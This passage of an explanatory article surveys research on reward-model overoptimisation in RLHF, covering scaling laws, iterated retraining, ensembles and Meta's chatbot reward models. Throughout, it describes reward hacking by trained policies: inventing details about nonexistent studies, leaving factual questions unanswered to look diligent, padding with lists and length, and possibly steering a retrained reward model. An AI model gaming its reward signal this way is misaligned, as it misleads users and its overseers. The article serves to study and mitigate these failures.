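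The same sensitivity makes the formula hard to use for planning. A developer who estimated β as 0.3 when it was 0.4 would aim for a distance at which most of the gain had disappeared.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas four times as many new comparisons helped substantially.

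Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the choice of a response resembles picking the best of many random draws with the help of M noisy comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. They prove that the gain in quality can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

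Here σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With plenty of data, the gain can grow with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once the KL budget exceeds what the data can support, more optimisation can't add quality and may reduce it.

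The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise a ceiling proportional to √(log M) by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. A straight line in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward and fitted far better than a line in M or √M. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. In these tests, they selected among a fixed policy's responses and did not train a new policy.

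### Training without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods still overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones, and used the models' win rates in place of the gold score.

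As the team loosened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, win rates rose and then fell. With loose penalties, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest deteriorated less, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimisation.

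Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to preference comparisons that don't fully determine the trained policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One person preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is the same whether the trained policy gives A and B 50% each or gives them 0.1% each and C the remaining 99.8%. Real preference data covers a minuscule fraction of possible responses, so training can shift a great deal of probability to responses that nobody has compared.

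The usual training statistics did not show the decline in quality. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the policy's implicit reward predicted people's preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. Length did not fully explain the decline either, since correcting for it changed the shape of the curve but quality still fell.

### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error increases.

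Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than t points is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion responses from the reference policy. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces responses with errors above a million points once in 100,000 responses, the average score still rises by about 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with the same spread, gaining 15 points through error alone would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

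When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily high and stay arbitrarily close to the starting policy without being any better than it. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy can raise quality without limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top-scoring responses. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur with low quality, and selecting for ever higher scores drives quality to its minimum.

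Current reward models don't seem to be in this situation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from the larger model. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the reward by less than 0.03 points. A stronger search might still find a worse sequence.

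Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause the decline seen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors must depend on quality, with high-error responses also tending to be bad. That is a more plausible explanation for a production failure than rare enormous errors, and a tighter KL penalty at least limits how far the policy can shift towards such responses.

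### Later experiments on newer models

Newer models also show a gap between proxy and gold scores, but their quality does not always fall outright. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and judged them with two 8-billion-parameter gold models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Yet quality levelled off instead of collapsing, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty.

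In one of these runs, the share of the score gain not matched by an improvement in real quality rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Independent noise would have kept that share constant, so even a plateau can involve more than noise.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a much steeper fall in creative writing experiments. The reward models were language models that compared two stories and wrote a verdict, and a 32-billion-parameter model provided the gold ratings. One policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and had dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would win about 15% of comparisons with its best version. It was also rated below a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge that had not been trained on the story comparisons.

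In this study too, larger reward models trained better policies, at least among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Increasing the size of these judges helped even when they were already larger than the policy.

There is less support for the idea that a more accurate reward model is a safer target. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set, but training with judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. A reward model's training signal may also affect its robustness. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*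 (2026), a proxy trained only to predict an expert model's scores was much less robust than one that also learned from the expert's written feedback.

Wang and colleagues found that reward models of equal accuracy can fail in opposite ways. They compared two proxy reward models matched at 79.8% accuracy, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Neither could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to responses that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. After training on it, the share of plain factual questions that policies left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% in one case and from 21% to 98% in the other.

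Both proxies also failed to penalise sycophancy, giving a response about the same score whether or not it adopted a user's wrong suggestion. Training didn't make sycophancy noticeably more common, because sycophantic responses scored no higher. A flaw that a reward model fails to detect becomes dangerous when responses with that flaw get higher scores.

KL divergence is still an unreliable guide to how much optimisation is safe. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour greatly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward rose and the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Over the whole run, 141 of 320 test answers changed from right to wrong, and only 4 changed from wrong to right.

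The effect of policy size is still unsettled. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding is based on only those two sizes. The weakness of Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model doesn't settle the question, because in DPO the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model.

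Most of these experiments also define quality by a model's judgement. Wang and colleagues checked their judge against judges from an unrelated model family, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs, but when Raychev and colleagues tried a different judge, the results were inconclusive. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

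## What retraining the reward model each round does and does not repair

Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed in their simulations while the policy moved away from the responses the reward model had been trained to score. In iterated RLHF, the developer retrains the reward model each round on comparisons of the new policy's responses.

In the earlier example, a reward model learned from short answers that longer is better, and the policy now writes 600-word answers as a result. If annotators then compare a 600-word answer with a 400-word one and choose the shorter, the retrained reward model can learn where length stops helping. The new comparisons cover long answers, on which the old reward model was least reliable.

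Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can correct a fault only if the answers in a pair differ in that fault, because a fault that both share cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. If the new policy always writes about 600 words, for example, both answers in every new pair are long, and the comparisons don't show whether 200 words would have been better. Pairing the new policy's answers with answers from other sources helps. For Meta's comparisons, Nie and colleagues drew the alternative answers from a pool of models, and also had a model rewrite responses according to experts' instructions.

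Nor can retraining close a gap between what annotators choose and what users want.

### What k rounds would gain in theory

Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to several rounds. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point, in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each step. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, and k rounds together give:

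R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round over the same distance, the gain is β × d × log k. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d* = k × exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × d*. Both the peak distance and the peak score are therefore k times what they were with one round. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, as in the earlier example:

| Rounds | Peak distance | KL divergence at peak (nats) | Gold score at peak | Gold score at d = 8 |
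|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 80 | 3.59 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 321 | 7.17 | 5.78 |

A policy that reaches d = 8 in one round has gone well past the point where its gold score peaks. With four rounds, it moves only 2 units while optimising against each reward model, and its gold score is still rising when the next reward model replaces the current one.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. This means each new reward model must score the improved policy's responses as accurately as the first scored the original policy's, which is optimistic if good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. The formula also assumes that the distances from each round add up, which requires every round to move the policy further in the same direction. A round that corrects bad behaviour learned in an earlier round takes training effort but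 adds nothing to the total distance.

The formula gives absurd results for very short rounds. Dividing d = 8 into 1,000 rounds gives a gold score of about 23, whereas the proxy score would have risen by only 8 if it rises by one point per unit of distance. The error comes from the formula's infinite slope at d = 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they did not determine.

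Even where the formula holds, iteration leaves α, and with it the losses from noise, unchanged. It reduces only the losses from unfamiliar responses.

### Four rounds in a simulation

Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and simulated annotators, to run the loop that Gao and colleagues had analysed only in theory. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, learned from these choices. The policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

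The team repeated this for four rounds and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, it scored the policy's responses to 2,000 instructions not used in training.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also shrank each round. For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

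Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By round four, the pooled reward model had 4,000 training comparisons, while the models trained on only the latest round or on a sample from all four rounds had 1,000 each. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, so pooling probably helped more by adding data than by adding variety. However, pooling makes each round of reward-model training take longer than the last.

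Average scores made the retrained reward models look better than they were. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because errors among the highest-scoring responses influence training most. The two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, though fastest in the first.

The policy's starting point mattered as much as the data. Policies that restarted from the base version improved in each round, while those that continued from the previous round's version overoptimised again in the second. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with better reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy producing few different responses after long training, which left a better reward model with little to rank.

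One compromise was to start each round from a policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. This improved the average gold score from round to round, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover. Both this approach and combining the reward models from different rounds worked better with the larger reward model.

These results don't confirm the k-round formula, because in the successful runs the policy restarted from the base version and was trained again with a better reward model, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. Retraining seems to have lowered β in the single-round curve.

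The failed runs are not a fair test of the formula either, because the formula describes short rounds that stop before the gold score falls, and these policies trained far past that point before continuing. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for developers who don't want to restart from the base policy.

Meta comes closer to restarting, because it begins fine-tuning its chatbots with Llama 3.1. But some of the fine-tuning examples came from models that had been through earlier rounds, so bad behaviour learned in those rounds could persist through the training data.

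Repeated retraining has no general guarantee of converging. A reward model is *performatively stable* if training a policy against it, and then retraining it on that policy's responses, produces the same reward model. One theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model under several conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in reward can lead to a very different policy.

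### When the policy moves faster than the corrections

A policy affects its future scores in two ways. It determines which responses the current reward model scores, and it supplies the responses the next reward model learns from. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that ordinary training fails because it accounts for only the first.

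The loop can be treated as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy leads by producing responses and the reward model follows by fitting the feedback on them. Calculating how a change in the policy alters its eventual score gives the usual training signal plus a *steering term*. For each response, this term measures how the policy's average score after retraining would change if that response had more weight in the reward model's training data.

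Calculating the steering term exactly is impractical for large models. Gauthier and colleagues therefore use an approximation that considers only how retraining would change the response's own score:

corrected reward = r − γ × (r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

Here r is the reward model's score for the response and U is its true quality. The squared gradient ‖∇r‖² measures how much a training step on the response would change its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones.

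Suppose γ × ‖∇r‖² is 0.5 for two responses, so the correction moves each score halfway to the response's true quality. The first response scores 5 but has a true quality of 3, so its corrected reward is 4. The second scores 4 and has a true quality of 4.5, so its corrected reward is 4.25. Ordinary training favours the first response, while training with the corrected reward, called *foresighted policy optimisation*, favours the second.

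Gauthier and colleagues want to prevent what they call *alignment collapse*, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those responses fails to bring the policy back to good ones. They say that this feedback reinforces the reward model's errors. But their step-by-step explanation suggests that retraining may correct the error the policy has been exploiting, though by then the policy has moved on to responses where the reward model makes other errors.

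The exact steering term could also encourage manipulation, because it gives a bonus to responses that would make the retrained reward model score the policy's output more highly, whether or not the output deserves it. Anticipating retraining therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour. The approximation is safer because it compares the score with true quality, which a developer doesn't know.

### Small simulations of collapse

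Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea without a language model. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, where true quality peaked at one location and fell steeply around it. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, it trained on the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it.

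The comparison gives the correction an advantage, because the corrected policy received information about true quality that the ordinary policy did not. The tests of ordinary training under different conditions are more useful to a developer. Enlarging the two layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as did keeping the small network but training it on every sample collected so far. Keeping the latest 500 samples instead of 50 did not reliably help.

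Collapse was most severe when the reward model was too small to represent true quality and had forgotten most of its earlier data. A small model has to trade accuracy in one region against accuracy in another. If it trains only on recent samples, it can lose what it had learned about the regions the policy has left.

The correction assumes that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction. This assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints examined in the team's own simulation, but the approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the supposedly exact one.

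The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and ran for 500 steps, with one prompt per step and a single random seed. At each step the policy generated eight responses of at most 32 tokens and trained on the one the selection rule picked. Only the reward model's final scoring layer could change.

One version of the correction used the simulated annotator's true preferences. The other, more practical version estimated the reward model's errors from its last two updates. It treated a response as overrated if retraining had just reduced that response's lead over a reference response. These estimates had the right sign about 93% of the time.

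The team then compared the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Excluding ties, a separate language model acting as judge preferred the policy corrected with true preferences to the ordinary one 63.2% of the time, and the practical version to the ordinary one 54.6% of the time. However, 374 of the practical version's 817 comparisons were ties, and counting each as half a win lowers its win rate to 52.5%. Its advantage was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

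The larger advantage may not come from foresight either. The simulated annotator was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it preferred responses to which it assigned higher probability. Correcting towards its preferences therefore pulled the policy back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty would, whereas the ordinary version selected responses on reward alone. Comparing the corrected policy with one trained under a KL penalty would show how much the correction adds.

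### Where the two papers disagree

The two simulations' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both, larger reward models and keeping all the earlier data helped, and the clearest failures occurred when the policy continued from its previous state.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary retraining tends to correct the reward model's errors. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that restarted from the base version improved even when the reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. If the policy were simply moving from one error to the next, it should have been able to exploit the old errors again, since the reward model was not trained on data from earlier rounds. That did not happen within four rounds.

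The size of the reward model didn't decide the outcome either. Wolf and colleagues' smaller reward model had a hundredth of the gold model's parameters, so it very probably couldn't reproduce all of the gold model's preferences. Retraining still narrowed the gap between the two models. Collapse may require a reward model that is too small, but that alone isn't enough to cause it.

The difference probably comes from how the two teams ran the loop. Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model from scratch on responses to many different instructions and restarted the policy, which then had to pass through ordinary responses again. Gauthier and colleagues updated both models continuously, using five new samples at a time from almost the same point. Such samples provide little information about where the policy will go next.

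The teams also explain the failure of continued policies differently. Wolf and colleagues blame the loss of variety in the responses, while Gauthier and colleagues blame the missing steering term. Neither team tested these explanations by continuing an overoptimised policy while forcing its responses to stay varied. If such a policy recovered with a better reward model, loss of variety would be the better explanation.

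A developer can act on the shared findings without settling the dispute. Keeping old comparisons and using a larger reward model are simpler than calculating a steering term. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether their correction still helps once a developer has done both.

### How quickly Meta's reward models went out of date

Meta's production data show how much a reward model can depend on recent comparisons. Nie and colleagues tested four successive pointwise reward models on batches of comparisons from different dates. Annotators judged finished conversations for the *static* batches and chatted with the character themselves for the *interactive* ones. The figures are percentages of annotators' choices that the reward model predicted correctly; 50% is chance.

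| Latest batch in training | Static, latest batch | Static, next batch | Interactive, latest batch | Interactive, next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sep 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 50.3 |
| 18 Oct 2024 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| 18 Nov 2024 | 72.5 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| 29 Dec 2024 | 74.2 | – | 66.9 | – |

On the next batch of interactive comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy on it by 12 to 14 percentage points, and accuracy on older batches held up. The December model scored 74.2% on the static comparisons from September, slightly more than the September model. These results support pooling the batches. Nie and colleagues attribute the retained accuracy to consistent annotation guidelines, which kept new comparisons from contradicting old ones.

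Changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop. The September model scored 57.2% on the static comparisons from October, 55.8% on those from November and 57.5% on those from December. Almost all of the loss came with the first new batch, whereas accuracy should have kept falling if the policy's gradual movement were the main cause. The batches may also have differed in their users, prompts and product features.

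The high scores on the latest batch also call for caution. In Meta's separate experiment on annotator agreement, reward models matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time. A score above 70% suggests that the batches had cleaner labels or easier pairs, or that the reward model had seen some of the test comparisons in training. If it had seen them, part of the drop on new batches would be ordinary overfitting.

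In either case, low accuracy on new comparisons makes the reward-model win rate less reliable. A policy trained against the current reward model generates responses that will appear in the next batch, and the same reward model scores them before annotators have compared any.

An outdated reward model doesn't by itself explain why V12 failed, because Meta's successful versions also came from outdated reward models. The reward model of 18 November, a week before V12's release, predicted the following batch better than its two predecessors had predicted theirs.

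Fresh prompts also helped. Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version of its chatbot and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the policy trained on the latest conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Each prompt includes the chatbot's earlier turns, so a policy trained on old prompts learns to continue conversations that an earlier version began. The test supports short rounds, but it didn't vary the reward model, so it doesn't measure the benefit of retraining it.

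### Correcting for drift within a round

Even a retrained reward model starts to go out of date with the first policy update. Collecting new comparisons after every update would be too slow, so researchers have looked for ways to adapt the reward model without new labels.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those the current policy would be likely to produce. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one response in a pair, and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. They retrain the reward model with these weights, train the policy further and repeat the process.

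A reward model that is too simple to match human preferences everywhere will fit them best where it has the most data. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, it would still be fitted to those responses rather than to the different ones the current policy writes. Reweighting shifts the fit towards the current policy's responses.

In summarising Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the new method. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three seeds. The gain on a chatbot task was smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5% with the same base model.

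The reweighting may account for little of this. The raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 in their main experiments. Even a pair that the current policy is 22,000 times as likely to produce then gets a weight of at most about 1.01, so the reward model trains on almost the same data as before.

The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy rather than the original one. In a single-seed test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full three-stage method. About two-thirds of the full method's improvement therefore came without any change to the reward model.

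Reweighting is also awkward with pooled production data, because it requires the probability of each response under the policy that generated it. Meta's comparisons, for example, included responses from several models as well as rewrites. Reweighting cannot make up for missing judgements about kinds of response that annotators have never compared.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update part of their reward model, R2M, at every training step. R2M takes as input both the text and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing a response. Only the final scoring layer and the component that combines the two inputs are updated, which keeps the amount of computation low.

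The team found that hidden states differ more between responses with different human preference labels than between those with the same label, so they carry information about preferences. Adding R2M to a standard reinforcement learning method raised the win rate by between 5.2% and 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, and by 6.3% on summarisation.

R2M's updates contain no new human judgements, however. For each prompt, the training pair consists of the responses the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, with the highest labelled as preferred. This can help the reward model keep scoring consistently as the policy changes, but it can't reveal that the ranking was wrong. If the reward model overrates confident falsehoods, a confident falsehood can become the preferred response in its next training pair.

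## Checking one scorer against others

If a policy has really improved, a scorer that played no part in its training should usually give it higher scores. If only the training reward model's scores rise, the policy has probably learned to exploit that model. A developer can keep a *held-out reward model*, trained on separate comparisons and never used as a training target, and check whether its scores rise along with the training scores.

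It is hard to find a scorer that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes, because reward models are often trained on labels from the same annotators or start from the same language model. If two of them overrate a response for the same reason, comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

### Two halves of the same data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues split Anthropic's comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters against one reward model, the *train* model, and scored the policies' responses with the other, the *test* model.

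The two scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the train model giving the higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Reward models don't share a zero point, so the team subtracted from each model's scores its average on several thousand held-out samples. This aligns the curves' starting points but not their scales. Larger test models gave steeper curves for the same policies, so a developer comparing reward models of different sizes could mistake a difference in scale for a divergence.

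A divergence also doesn't mean that the policy has got worse. Suppose the train score rises by 1 point in each of three stages of training, while the test score rises by 0.9, rises by 0.3, and then falls by 0.2. The policy still improved in the second stage and got worse only in the third.

Bai and colleagues warn that the experiment isn't conclusive, because the two reward models may fail in the same way. The two halves of the data came from the same annotators, who followed the same instructions and judged responses from the same chatbots. A test model can reveal errors caused by the particular comparisons in the other half, but if annotators in both halves preferred confident answers to correct ones, both reward models would learn that preference and the curves would not diverge.

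### Predicted and actual human ratings

Asking people is a more direct test. Bai and colleagues saved snapshots of a policy during training and had crowdworkers talk to two of them at a time, choosing the better response at each turn. They converted both these choices and the reward model's scores into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. One point of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points.

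The policy improved by both measures, but the reward model predicted much larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices supported. The team considered three explanations:

- **Different conversations.** The reward model had scored single responses at the end of conversations that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' tests, the competing snapshots wrote every turn.
- **Adding up differences.** If snapshot A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2 points, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 98% chance of beating C. Real preferences may not add up so neatly.
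- **Errors in the reward model.** It may simply have overrated the later snapshots.

To separate these, the team applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' own conversations, which removed a significant part of the discrepancy. Using only the reward model's choice in each pair, and ignoring the margin, made little further difference.

Part of the reward model's apparent failure came from comparing two different tests. To compare a reward model with people, a developer should have it score the same responses that people judged.

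The comparison also becomes harder as the policy improves. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between responses from the early models, 70% between responses produced with rejection sampling, and 67% between responses from the latest policies. Good responses are harder to tell apart, so a reward model becomes less accurate as the developer starts to rely on finer distinctions.

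### Reward models with different origins

A second reward model is more informative if it was trained on different data. In *Llama 2* (2023), a report on an earlier family of Meta chatbots, the team used its latest reward models to choose between candidate responses in each of five rounds. As a safeguard, the team also scored the responses with a more general reward model trained on various open-source preference datasets. The scores did not diverge, and the team suggested that regular updates might be helping to prevent divergence. This is encouraging, but two reward models that shared an error would also have agreed.

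The team's other comparisons show how a lead can shrink when the judge changes. The team's own reward models rated the chatbot above ChatGPT from the third RLHF version onwards. With GPT-4 as judge, the lead was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters then compared the largest model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. It won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%, so it won 52.6% of those with a winner. The prompts differed between these tests, so the change of judge does not explain the whole difference.

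Changing whether a reward model scores responses singly or in pairs seems to add less independence than changing its training data. For Meta's later social chatbots, the pairwise win rate was 3.9 points below the pointwise one for V12, 1.1 points above it for V13, 4.1 points below for V14 and 6.6 points below for V15. V12's gap was therefore unremarkable, although its internal and user win rates differed by 27 points.

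Different data doesn't guarantee independence either: the scores from Meta's user-signal models also kept rising up to V12.

### Training against several reward models

Instead of keeping extra reward models for checking, a developer can train the policy against an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores are combined. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, compares three ways to combine them:

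- **Mean:** average the scores.
- **Worst case:** use the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** take the average and subtract λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.5. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, but only because of the 7, which may be a serious overestimate. The worst-case score, the lowest of the five, is 2 for the first response and 2.5 for the second. The uncertainty-weighted score subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. With λ = 0.5, it is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 for the first response and 2.5 for the second, whose variance is zero. Both of these cautious methods therefore rank the second response higher.

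Coste and colleagues tested these methods in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They also ran it with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among annotators. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

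Even with this limited variety, ensembles raised the final gold score in best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but using the mean score still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large to prevent it, which substantially reduced performance. Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

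Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that combining reward models can go wrong because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so one model's scores may all be higher than another's. If one model scores two responses 1 and 2 and another scores them 12 and 11, taking the lowest score for each response selects the first model's score both times, so the second model has no influence. The team fixed this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

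Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as putting several scoring layers on one shared network or giving each member its own small set of extra parameters (LoRA). In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles worked better against reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward model. These designs usually make the members more alike, and an ensemble helps only where its members differ.

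### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the shared starting point matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text each model saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per size.

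The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

When a reward model selected the response it scored highest, other reward models built from the same pretrained model also overrated that response, while those built from a different one scored it significantly lower. The difference did not disappear in larger models. The test by Bai and colleagues may therefore have understated the problem, because its two reward models shared pretraining data.

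Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also did better as training targets. In best-of-n sampling, the summaries they selected beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, the score from a larger evaluation model fell during overoptimisation most often for single reward models and least often for ensembles with different pretraining.

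Some faults persisted in every ensemble. In the human comparisons for helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts. When the team instead rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer opportunities for error.

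All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so combining their scores made no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members' scores differ on borderline cases similar to their training data but can agree closely on responses far outside it, because all the members extrapolate the same pattern in the same way.

The evaluator can also share the fault. The larger evaluation model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. When the team instead judged the policies with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, the team found more cases where quality fell as training continued.

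These results are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, possibly because of the simulation. The gold model also defined true quality, so the experiment could reveal errors the proxies made in learning its preferences, but not errors in the preferences themselves. Both kinds of error matter with human annotators.

Using unrelated models isn't a complete solution either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the policy trained on their average judgement. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The panel could have been more independent, since one of the judges was the policy itself, and there are more cautious ways to combine judgements than averaging them.

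### Disagreement as a warning signal

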